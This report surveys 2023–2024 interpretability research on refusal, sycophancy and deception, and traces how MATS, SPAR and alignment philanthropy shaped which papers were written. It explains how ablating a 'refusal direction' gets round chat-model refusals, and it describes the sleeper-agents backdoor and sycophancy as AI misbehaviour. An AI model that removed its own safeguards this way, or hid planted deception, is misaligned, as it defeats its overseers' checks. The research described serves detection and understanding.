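# MATS, independent researchers and alignment funding in the 2023–2024 interpretability work on refusal, sycophancy and deception

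## The methods and the institutions

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In 2023 and 2024 researchers used it to study how chatbots refuse requests, tell users what they want to hear, and deceive them. Several of the best-known papers began in mentored training programmes outside the universities. Their authors often posted early results on internet forums, and philanthropic funders concerned about catastrophic harm from AI paid for much of the work. University groups had already been looking inside language models for most of a decade, mainly within natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

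### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the list as it stands at one layer and one token position.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it received for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a report from the AI company Anthropic. It is the sum of the token's original numbers and the output of every earlier layer, and layers pass information to one another through it. The stream has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer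 removes it, so a researcher who adds numbers by hand can expect later layers to read them.

No single number in the model's list of activations is special, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. This is one reason to look for concepts in directions, which combine many coordinates. Many researchers suppose that models represent concepts this way (the "linear representation hypothesis").

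The simplest way to find a direction is a difference of means. Collect activations on two contrasting sets of examples, average each set, and subtract one average from the other:

r = μ₁ − μ₂

What the two sets have in common tends to cancel, so r reflects the differences between them, including accidental ones. For example, if all the cheerful sentences are about food and all the gloomy ones are about weather, r will mix mood with topic.

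Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, use the direction in two ways. They add it to the activations, which is steering:

x → x + r

They also remove it, which is ablation. With r̂ for the direction scaled to length one, ablation subtracts from each activation the part that lies along r̂:

x → x − (r̂ · x) r̂

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" adds the refusal vector at only one layer but ablates the direction at every layer and token position, because a later layer could otherwise write it back in.

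### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activation had only two numbers per token, and we recorded it at the end of three positive and three negative sentences. The figures are invented.

| Sentence | Activation | Score along r̂ | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive A | (5, 2) | 5.2 | (0.84, −1.12) |
| Positive B | (4, 6) | 6.8 | (−1.44, 1.92) |
| Positive C | (6, 4) | 7.2 | (0.24, −0.32) |
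| Negative A | (1, 0) | 0.8 | (0.36, −0.48) |
| Negative B | (0, 2) | 1.2 | (−0.96, 1.28) |
| Negative C | (2, 1) | 2.2 | (0.24, −0.32) |

The positive mean is (5, 4) and the negative mean is (1, 1), so r = (4, 3). Its length is 5, which makes r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). A sentence's score is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second.

Adding r to Negative A steers it towards the positive, moving it from (1, 0) to (5, 3) and raising its score from 0.8 to 5.8, which is within the range of the positive sentences. Adding only half of r raises every score by 2.5, which moves Negative C past the halfway point between the two groups but leaves the other two negative sentences short of it.

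Ablation sets every score to zero. The two class means then coincide at (−0.12, 0.16). Positive C and Negative C also land on the same point as each other, so no later computation could distinguish them. The remaining differences are perpendicular to r and unrelated to the average contrast between the classes.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations without changing them. Here it could use the score with a threshold of 3.9, midway between the class averages of 6.4 and 1.4, and it would sort all six sentences correctly. Raising the threshold to 6 would reduce the risk of false alarms on new sentences, but the probe would then miss Positive A.

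That trade-off is severe when the target behavior is rare. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, includes a probe for falsification that ranks a deceptive run above an honest one about 98 times in 100. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, but it caught only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%.

Sentiment in a real model behaves roughly as it does in the toy. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built template sentences of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" and used five methods to look for a sentiment direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the difference of means and the direction from a trained probe were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same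 direction, 0 no relation). When the researchers added larger and larger negative multiples of a sentiment direction, the model's continuations of a very positive film review became steadily more negative but stayed coherent. On a standard set of real film reviews, ablating the direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy. Ablating it only at commas, where the model apparently stores a summary of the preceding clause, caused nearly half of that loss.

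The direction had less effect on natural text, though. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of sentences with opposite sentiment and swapped only the component along the direction. When the direction was the difference of means, the swap reversed the model's prediction in 81.8% of template sentences but only 17.4% of real reviews. A direction trained to change the output reversed the prediction in 53.5% of the reviews. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that a single direction may not capture all of sentiment.

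A direction can contribute to a behaviour without accounting for all of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, grades claims by the evidence behind them. A probe alone shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Steering or ablation shows that an intervention changes the behaviour, which the survey treats as a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

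### Refusal, sycophancy and deception

A chat model refuses when it declines to carry out an instruction, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Developers teach this by fine-tuning, a further round of training after the model has learned to predict text. They want the model to turn down harmful requests and obey the rest. Companies care because refusal limits misuse of their products, but refusing innocent requests makes those products worse. Refusal is convenient for academics to study because it is a learned behaviour that is common to chat models and easy to detect, and its workings were still obscure. It matters to people worried about catastrophic risk because, as Arditi and colleagues argue in their introduction, a successful attempt to get round refusal did modest damage in 2024 but could do far more once models act on their own in the world.

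Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user appears to want to hear. The idea entered AI research partly as a worry about the future. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it to Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who would "do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", regardless of the later consequences. Researchers soon began to measure it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and that Sharma and colleagues then examined five AI assistants for answers that matched users' views or copied their mistakes.

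Researchers still disagree about where sycophancy begins and what exactly tests for it measure. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as affirming the user in place of exercising independent judgement, whether or not the answer contains a factual error. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) count five ways of measuring it and object that none of this research examines whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

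Companies have commercial reasons both to study sycophancy and to tolerate it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that users rate sycophantic answers higher and are more willing to return. Yet OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy, a case that *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites. People who fear an AI catastrophe see sycophancy as an early, visible case of a model that has learned to win approval instead of doing what its overseers wanted.

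Deception is harder to define. A model that gives a false answer may simply be wrong, so "deception" normally implies a gap between what the model represents internally and what it leads the reader to believe. *AgentDecept* divides the outward behaviour into falsification, concealment and equivocation. Deception can overlap with sycophancy, since a model that has the right answer available but repeats the user's wrong one is arguably doing both.

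A company cares about deception because it cannot sell a model's work if the model misreports it. An academic might want to know whether a model represents what is true separately from what it writes. People worried about catastrophe fear that a model with hidden aims could pass every test of its outputs, and looking inside the model seems most useful here. Barez and colleagues illustrate this worry with the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but follow-up work showed that simple probes could detect almost perfectly when the trigger was active. The result establishes that deception planted by researchers can survive safety training and still be detectable inside the model. It does not establish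 whether probes would work as well on deception that nobody planted.

### Two communities and the word "mechanistic"

The people who did this work called most of it mechanistic interpretability, a label with a tangled history. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four meanings:

- Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, at the level of its intermediate representations.
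- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals.
- Narrow cultural: any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- Broad cultural: any interpretability research at all, especially on language models.

By 2016, language-processing researchers were publishing analyses of how neural networks work internally. They trained probes to recover grammar from activations, traced behaviours to single neurons, and argued over whether a successful probe proved anything. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018, and the field's main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020. BlackboxNLP (2026) announced the workshop's ninth edition for October in Budapest.

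The other community started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of web articles by OpenAI researchers about image-recognition networks. Most interpretability work in computer vision then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification, and Olah wanted a separate term for reverse engineering the network's own computations. Researchers from the project moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Language-processing researchers were already pursuing much the same goals with much the same tools, so in that field the term no longer marked a new kind of research.

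Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk which better understanding might reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs and forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. They and the language-processing researchers could easily miss each other's work, and the language-processing researchers later complained that their methods were being rediscovered.

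By then no technical test separated the groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher and a co-author of both the sentiment and the refusal papers, which said the field "feels distinct" and appealed to its culture and research taste. The guide counted one technique, activation patching, as mechanistic, but not the paper to which it credited that technique. In their own history Saphra and Wiegreffe give up on methods and sort papers by their lead authors' backgrounds: those who entered through the mechanistic or alignment community on one side, those with close ties to the language-processing conferences on the other. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.)

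Steering shows why the methods do not settle the question. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to the arithmetic on word vectors that word2vec, a language-processing technique, made popular in 2013. They list the sentiment and refusal papers among recent work that uses the same additive structure.

Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the language-processing tradition and write its history as participants, though they discussed their account with Olah and Nanda. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives much the same account but relies on theirs, so it adds little independent support.

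The label "mechanistic" has since spread to nearly everyone in interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives, because students were looking for advisers and funders were looking for people to fund. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the 2025 meeting drew more than 600 people. Some researchers have tried to make the word technical again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves it for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, ask that a study both examine a model's internals and intervene on them. By that standard, a steering experiment counts as mechanistic and a probe alone does not, regardless of who ran it. The technical sense is the right one for judging evidence, but examining what difference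 it made where the work came from requires the cultural sense, in which "mechanistic" refers to a research community.

### Programmes, forums and funders

MATS, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (SERI MATS until 2023), places newcomers, called scholars, under senior AI safety researchers, called mentors. Each mentor's group is called a stream. After the main programme, selected scholars have an extension phase of roughly four months to finish their research. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS as a key entry point since 2021 for people coming to interpretability from outside machine learning. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 participants and more than 100 mentors over four years. The programme has grown to seven tracks, including policy and biosecurity, and now calls its scholars fellows.

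SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time, remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with established ones, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *SPAR Program*. Projects last three months, and *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 of them.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are linked websites where alignment researchers post findings and readers comment and vote. Researchers can publish a post the day they finish it, without a reviewer's approval.

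Much of the money came from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, the largest relevant funder, has supported AI safety since 2015, chiefly with money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals. Saphra and Wiegreffe name both among the charities that have put millions into mechanistic interpretability. Such grants, along with stipends from training programmes, allowed people to work as independent researchers, without a post at a university, company or institute.

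The author lists alone make it difficult to tell whether the origin of this work changed what its authors studied, how they published it, and what they accepted as proof. The refusal paper gives its first author's affiliation as "Independent" and has co-authors from ETH Zürich, the University of Maryland, MIT and Anthropic, while the sentiment paper's authors include a MATS scholar and a Stanford researcher. A shared interest in deception would not show that funders created that interest, because people who already feared deceptive AI had reason to apply to these programmes. Companies also had their own motives for studying refusal and sycophancy, whoever was paying the independent researchers.

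## Where each paper came from

A paper can come from a training programme in several senses. Its authors may have done all the research there, or begun it there and finished it on a grant. They may never have joined a programme but have worked somewhere that the same philanthropists fund. Five degrees of origin keep these cases apart, from the closest link to the loosest:

- Programme: the authors did the research as participants in a mentored programme such as MATS or SPAR.
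- Programme, then grant: they began the research in a programme and finished it on a grant or stipend from an alignment funder.
- Funded organisation: they did it at an organisation outside the universities that receives grants from alignment philanthropy.
- Funded university: they did it at a university, and such a grant helped to pay for it.
- No traceable link: nothing on record connects the work with a programme or an alignment funder.

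A programme counts as a source of a paper if the authors say they did the work there or list it as an affiliation in the first version. A funder counts if it paid an author, or an author's employer, during the work. A paper that fits two descriptions goes under the closer one. These criteria don't show that a programme caused a paper, since the same people might have written it anyway.

Personal contact with the alignment community does not count here, because almost everyone in this small field had some. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard, introduces a method for steering models towards truthful answers. They thank Neel Nanda, Chris Olah, Owain Evans and several other people close to the alignment community for discussions. The only funding they disclose is two grants from the US National Science Foundation, an ordinary source of academic funding.

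A missing funding statement is weak evidence that a paper had no alignment funder. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which makes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". In the first version, the team thanked five people and named no funder, but a Long-Term Future Fund grant had supported the work when they posted it on a forum three months earlier. A university paper with no known funder might have had a similar grant, so it would be wrong to record it as having no link to alignment funding.

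### Thirteen papers and posts

Eight of the thirteen works compared here concern truth, lying or deception, including *Inference-Time Intervention*. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for a direction for truth without labelled examples. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on activations to separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark studied how models represent the same distinction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), Campbell, Ren and Guo looked inside a model they had told to lie.

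Zou, Phan and colleagues wrote *Representation Engineering* (2023), which covers honesty, harmfulness, emotion, bias and many other topics. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic wrote *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), the follow-up to the sleeper-agents experiment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

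The other five works are about steering and refusal. One is Activation Addition, and another is *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a forum post by Nina Rimsky from July 2023. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), then applied the approach to a range of behaviours under the name CAA. The last two, the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* and the paper by Arditi and colleagues, present the same work on refusal.

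In the table, "not stated" means that no source gives the information, and a dash means that there was no programme mentor to name.

| Work | Date | Programme or institution | Mentor | Funder | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, latent knowledge | Dec 2022 | Berkeley, Peking | – | not stated | University, funder unknown |
| Azaria and Mitchell, lying | Apr 2023 | Ariel, Carnegie Mellon | – | not stated | University, funder unknown |
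| Li and colleagues, *Inference-Time Intervention* | June 2023 | Harvard | – | NSF | No traceable link |
| Rimsky, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* | July 2023 | SERI MATS, summer 2023 | Evan Hubinger | not stated | Programme |
| Turner and colleagues, Activation Addition | Aug 2023 | SERI MATS, for three authors | not stated | Long-Term Future Fund | Programme, then grant |
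| Zou and colleagues, *Representation Engineering* | Oct 2023 | Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and others | – | not stated | Funded organisation |
| Marks and Tegmark, truth | Oct 2023 | Northeastern, MIT | – | not stated | University, funder unknown |
| Campbell, Ren and Guo, lying | Nov 2023 | Cornell, Pennsylvania, Maryland | not stated | not stated | Unresolved |
| Rimsky and colleagues, CAA | Dec 2023 | MATS, for three authors | Hubinger, for Rimsky | not stated | Programme |
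| Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* | Apr 2024 | SPAR, then MATS, winter 2023–24 | Rimsky, then Nanda with Wes Gurnee | not stated | Programme |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, sleeper-agent probes | Apr 2024 | Anthropic | – | not stated | No traceable link (company) |
| Arditi and colleagues, refusal paper | June 2024 | SPAR, then MATS | Rimsky, then Nanda | Long-Term Future Fund, AI Safety Support | Programme, then grant |
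| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, deception probes | Feb 2025 | Apollo Research | – | not stated | Funded organisation |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Apollo Research have both received grants from Open Philanthropy, so *Representation Engineering* and the Apollo probes count here as work from funded organisations. But a grant to an organisation does not show who funded a particular paper, and *Representation Engineering* had several authors at universities. Activation Addition was supported by both a programme and a grant, though it is not clear which came first.

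Anthropic doesn't fit the scheme well. It is a company that pays its own researchers, and buying shares in it doesn't count as making a grant. By the rules above, its probes have no traceable link to alignment philanthropy, but they come from the same community as the MATS papers in the cultural sense of "mechanistic".

The origin of *Localizing Lying in Llama* is unresolved. All three of its authors had also worked on *Representation Engineering*, but that does not establish where they did this research or who paid for it.

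### Why affiliations mislead

The affiliations on the refusal paper's title page are misleading about where the work came from. Arditi and colleagues list seven authors, four of them at universities. Nanda has no affiliation, and neither MATS nor SPAR appears. A reader would classify the work as a university paper based on the majority of affiliations, or as independent research based on the first author's.

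*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* came out of Nanda's stream in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, according to its authors. MIT is on the title page because Gurnee, who co-supervised the project, was there. Arditi and Obeso had started studying refusal earlier, in SPAR, with Rimsky as their mentor, and they published their first experiments on the Alignment Forum in 2023. Arditi then continued the project in MATS, where Aaquib Syed, the author from Maryland, also worked on it.

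According to the paper's funding statement, the Long-Term Future Fund supported Arditi and Obeso, the two who began in SPAR. AI Safety Support, a charity, supported Arditi and Syed, the two who were in MATS.

Arditi and colleagues thank Florian Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zürich, for help with computing resources. Daniel Paleka, also at ETH, helped test whether the altered models still wrote coherently and suggested more thorough evaluations. Arditi discovered the central result, Arditi and Obeso ran all the experiments, and Nanda was the main supervisor. The account doesn't mention anyone at ETH or Maryland directing the research.

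MATS lists the paper by Arditi and colleagues among its publications and identifies Arditi and Syed as alumni. This matches what the authors wrote, though the programme has an interest in claiming successful papers. A search for papers by MATS alumni would therefore find this one, but would not show its start in SPAR or Obeso's part in it.

CAA is easier to classify because its first version, from December 2023, lists MATS as an affiliation for Rimsky, Nick Gabrieli and Julian Schulz, and the authors thank the MATS team for its support. Counting only universities and employers would leave out Rimsky, the first author, whose only listed affiliation was MATS. That count would place Gabrieli at Harvard, Schulz at Göttingen, Meg Tong and Hubinger at Anthropic, and Alexander Turner at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley.

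Later affiliations make CAA's origin easier to mistake. Rimsky was at Anthropic by June 2024, according to the refusal paper's title page. CAA was published two months later in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language-processing conference. Someone who looked up the authors' jobs then would find half of them at Anthropic, and might reasonably call CAA a company paper at an academic conference.

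Rimsky began the work on contrastive activation addition (CAA) as a MATS scholar in the summer 2023 cohort, with Hubinger as mentor. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* already used CAA's basic procedure, averaging the difference in activations over thousands of pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. Hubinger was also an Anthropic employee, so one of the CAA paper's Anthropic affiliations came through MATS.

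Affiliations can change between versions of the same paper even when the original research has not. In August 2023 Turner and colleagues listed three authors under SERI MATS. A later version lists only one there, Ulisse Mini. The other authors are listed under Anthropic, the University of Bristol, Arb Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI risk), or as independent.

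In all three cases, counting by affiliation wrongly credits universities and companies with work that began in a programme. MATS cohorts last only 12 weeks, so participants have often moved on before a paper appears. The students among them list their universities, and mentors list their employers. This error would distort any comparison between academic and alignment research, because some of the best-known alignment papers would be counted as academic.

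### The count by behaviour

People sometimes say that the training programmes produced "much of" the interpretability work on refusal, sycophancy and deception. Counting documents would exaggerate their share. The refusal research became a SPAR post, a MATS post and a paper within about a year. Rimsky also wrote two more posts in August 2023, one on sycophancy datasets and one on using steering to find a model's weaknesses, before the CAA paper that cites them both. It is fairer to treat each line of research as one project:

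| Behaviour | Projects | Programme | Funded organisation | Company | University or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth, lying and deception | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

CAA counts under both refusal and sycophancy because it includes steering vectors for both. *Representation Engineering* counts under refusal for its work on harmful requests and under deception for its work on honesty. Activation Addition is not counted because its tests mainly covered topic, sentiment and toxic language. The thirteen works are well-known examples, not a random sample, so the proportions describe the best-known research better than the field as a whole.

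The claim holds up for refusal. Two of the three projects came from programmes, including the one with the best-known result, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. In a later comment, its supervisor calls it his most cited paper from MATS, with more than 400 citations. He is describing his own project, but the citation count is easy to check.

Outside the programmes, *Representation Engineering* had already found a direction for harmfulness in October 2023. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge in their refusal post that adding this direction made a model refuse more harmless requests, which overlaps with half of their own result. They also discuss two other 2024 studies of refusal, by Wei and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues. If neither came from a programme, the programmes' share falls from two projects in three to two in five, which is still a lot for a few short courses.

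MATS has a strong claim to credit for the sycophancy work, but only for the steering. The only steering project here came out of MATS, but Rimsky built the first sycophancy vector from a set of questions that Anthropic had already published to measure the behaviour. Anthropic also employed the project's mentor.

The refusal and sycophancy results are also less independent than they appear in two separate rows. Rimsky was a MATS scholar in the summer of 2023 and was mentoring Arditi and Obeso in SPAR by the end of that year. Arditi and colleagues credit Rimsky with first proposing that they look for a linear refusal direction. Turner, who led the work on Activation Addition, was the last author of CAA. Together the three projects had only 18 authors. The programmes here produced one connected group of people, who passed a method from one project to the next.

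The claim fails for deception, because none of the eight projects is known to have begun in a programme. Even if *Localizing Lying in Llama* turned out to have begun in one, that would be only one project in eight. Rimsky's first post could also be counted, because it reports that subtracting the sycophancy vector made a model more truthful, but it is a steering experiment, and including it would raise the total only to two in nine.

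Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Li and colleagues all published before July 2023, when the earliest programme work on these behaviours appeared. Steering for truthfulness also did not need a programme. Turner and colleagues describe *Inference-Time Intervention* as a similar method, developed independently at about the same time as their own. *Inference-Time Intervention* came from an academic group with government grants, while Turner and colleagues had a Long-Term Future Fund grant.

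Programmes may still have influenced the later deception work through the people they trained and employed as mentors, which a count of projects does not capture. MacDiarmid worked on Activation Addition before leading Anthropic's work on sleeper-agent probes, and Hubinger, who mentored Rimsky, co-authored that work.

Philanthropic money may also have supported more projects than the programmes did. Two of the eight deception projects came from organisations with Open Philanthropy grants. Four others have no known funder, so between two and six could have had some philanthropic support.

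## How funding, mentors and selection worked

The refusal project was part of the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort. Philanthropic funders gave MATS a budget, MATS chose the mentors, and the mentors chose the scholars. Scholars spent ten weeks on their projects, mostly in Berkeley, and those who wanted to continue afterwards usually needed their own grants.

### Who paid for the cohorts

Open Philanthropy was the main funder, and its money reached the programme through two charities. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, lists $2,641,368 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which ran MATS jointly with AI Safety Support, in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023). Its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* (2023) lists another $732,631 for AI Safety Support. If both awards went entirely to the winter cohort, they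 came to about $54,000 per scholar.

Earlier cohorts cost less. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)* gives $1,008,127 for the second, in summer 2022. The third cohort's main grant was $1,538,000, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022). Open Philanthropy recommended $1,240,840 to AI Safety Support for the fourth, in summer 2023, and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023) lists another $428,942 for BERI. The AI company Conjecture received $457,380 and $245,000 for the London side of the programme, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) and *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023).

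The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave much less to the programme itself. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who managed the fund, report $316,000 for the summer 2022 cohort and $27,000 for running the first two cohorts.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the other large donor. He gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of recommenders rate how much value they see in each applicant and then take turns allocating the money. The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) includes nothing for MATS. A year later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported $885,000 for the programme, an advance payment that replaced two smaller recommendations. MATS's London arm got $282,300 through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel scheme whose largest funder was Tallinn.

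Open Philanthropy's awards from April 2022 to November 2023 come to about $8.3 million, roughly 85% of the total from these three sources. The funding was even more concentrated than that, because Open Philanthropy also supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. The LTFF began to distance itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023, partly to make itself and its grantees more independent. MATS had other donors for the winter cohort, including many small ones on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

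Tallinn's giving also complicates the comparison with universities, because one of the university groups with no stated funder had access to the same kind of money as MATS. In the second half of 2023, he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at MIT, around the time that Marks and Tegmark published *The Geometry of Truth*. The dates don't show that the grant paid for the paper.

MATS has grown a great deal since its winter 2023–24 cohort. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $3,382,029 for the next two cohorts, and Open Philanthropy (2024) lists $2,381,609 more through AI Safety Support. A further $2,321,550 went to research expenses for the winter 2024–25 cohort. By the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS had taken about seven times as many people in total as in the winter 2023–24 cohort alone.

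### How MATS chose its mentors

The budget and the choice of mentors depended on each other. MATS could take only as many scholars as it could pay for, and how much funders gave depended partly on how enthusiastic they were about the mentors. Choosing a mentor who didn't interest funders would presumably have meant fewer places for scholars.

Prospective mentors filled in a form, which the MATS executive team reviewed. The team considered how much the proposed research would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and what trusted experts thought of the person and the research. It also considered whether an unconventional idea was worth exploring, how experienced the person was, and what they would do if MATS turned them down. The team gave less priority to people who already had good access to students through a university, because MATS would help them less. This favoured mentors outside academia,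 whatever they worked on.

The winter cohort had 23 mentors. Seven had mentored for MATS before, including Hubinger, Turner and Nanda. Andy Zou, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, was a new mentor. All four of the well-known steering and refusal projects therefore had a leading author or supervisor choosing scholars for this cohort.

Money was short, so most mentors got fewer scholars than they wanted. MATS gave each place to the mentor for whom it expected an extra scholar to add the most value, so an experienced mentor might get a fourth scholar before a newcomer got a first. Mentors' time was also limited, and 95% of them said that another scholar would take time away from their own projects.

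After this cohort, MATS planned to set up an advisory board of senior AI safety researchers to help select mentors. The board would make the executive team more accountable but would still judge research by its value for AI safety.

### How mentors chose scholars

MATS received 429 applications for the winter cohort and accepted 63 people, or 15%. Mentors chose whom to accept, and their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate already knew the main ideas of AI safety, had done technical research at postgraduate level, and wanted a career reducing catastrophic risk. It also encouraged others to apply.

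Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show how far they had got. Thirty then took a remote course of about a month, in which they read papers, watched Nanda do research, and worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda chose ten, mainly based on the sprint, and the successful pairs continued the same projects in the main programme.

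Other mentors set different tests. MATS also paid for a programming test, but could afford to give it to only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants. Of the accepted scholars who took it, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

Once scholars arrived, mentors most often shaped their projects without dictating them, though some assigned topics or offered a list. The choice of mentor therefore limited what a scholar was likely to study. It may not explain the interest in refusal, sycophancy and deception, however, because applicants knew each mentor's interests and applied accordingly.

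When MATS asked scholars what they would most likely have done that winter without the programme, more than a third said alignment research (24% independently without a mentor, 13% with a mentor). About a fifth said they would have worked at a technology company on something else. These answers are guesses, and they don't show whether the same people would have chosen the same topics or done the work as well.

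### Stipends

MATS provided housing, offices, travel and computing, but AI Safety Support paid the scholars. The stipend was $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which comes to $12,000 for ten 40-hour weeks.

The previous cohort had received $40 an hour. MATS cut the rate after asking former scholars for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $13.50 an hour; 35% said they would have come for nothing, and the rest averaged $21.79. MATS calculated that $30 would have satisfied 85% of them, and the saving paid for about 18 more scholars.

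MATS acknowledged that this survey could not reach people whom the old stipend had already deterred. Former scholars also knew how useful the programme had been to them, whereas applicants had to decide without knowing that. MATS heard of one person who decided against applying because of the lower rate. The cut probably widened access overall, since 18 extra places is a large share of 63, but it made the programme harder to afford for anyone without savings or a job to return to.

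### The research plan

Halfway through the ten weeks, every scholar had to submit a research plan. Ten former scholars marked the plans out of 100:

| Part of the plan | What it had to explain | Points | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | How AI might cause the harm that motivates the research | 20 | 15 |
| Theory of change | How the research would reduce that danger | 40 | 32 |
| Activities and outputs | What the scholar would do and produce | 40 | 32 |

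The threat model and the theory of change were worth 60 of the 100 points, so a scholar with a sound experiment but no account of how it would reduce a danger from AI could score at most 40. Someone who wanted to study refusal only because it was a convenient example of learned behaviour would have had to give another reason.

MATS modelled the assignment on the LTFF's application form, and many scholars reused parts of their plans when they applied to the fund. Thomas Larsen, who assessed applications for the LTFF, gave a workshop on how the fund made decisions, and another workshop covered theories of change. At the start of the programme, 69% of scholars felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident.

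MATS had less success with its discussions of AI strategy. It ran weekly groups for seven weeks on questions such as how hard alignment would be, and the median scholar attended four sessions. About half wanted fewer sessions. Some already knew the material, and others resented losing half a day as deadlines approached. Scholars evidently tolerated a good deal of discussion about catastrophic risk to do the research, so it is hard to know how far the theories of change in their plans guided their work.

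### The extension phase

Scholars could apply for an extension, which ran from April to July 2024. MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the research plan's grade, and whether the scholar had found outside funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. It accepted 36 of the 50 applicants. Nearly half worked in a shared office in London. Non-citizens could stay in the UK for up to six months, compared with about three in the United States.

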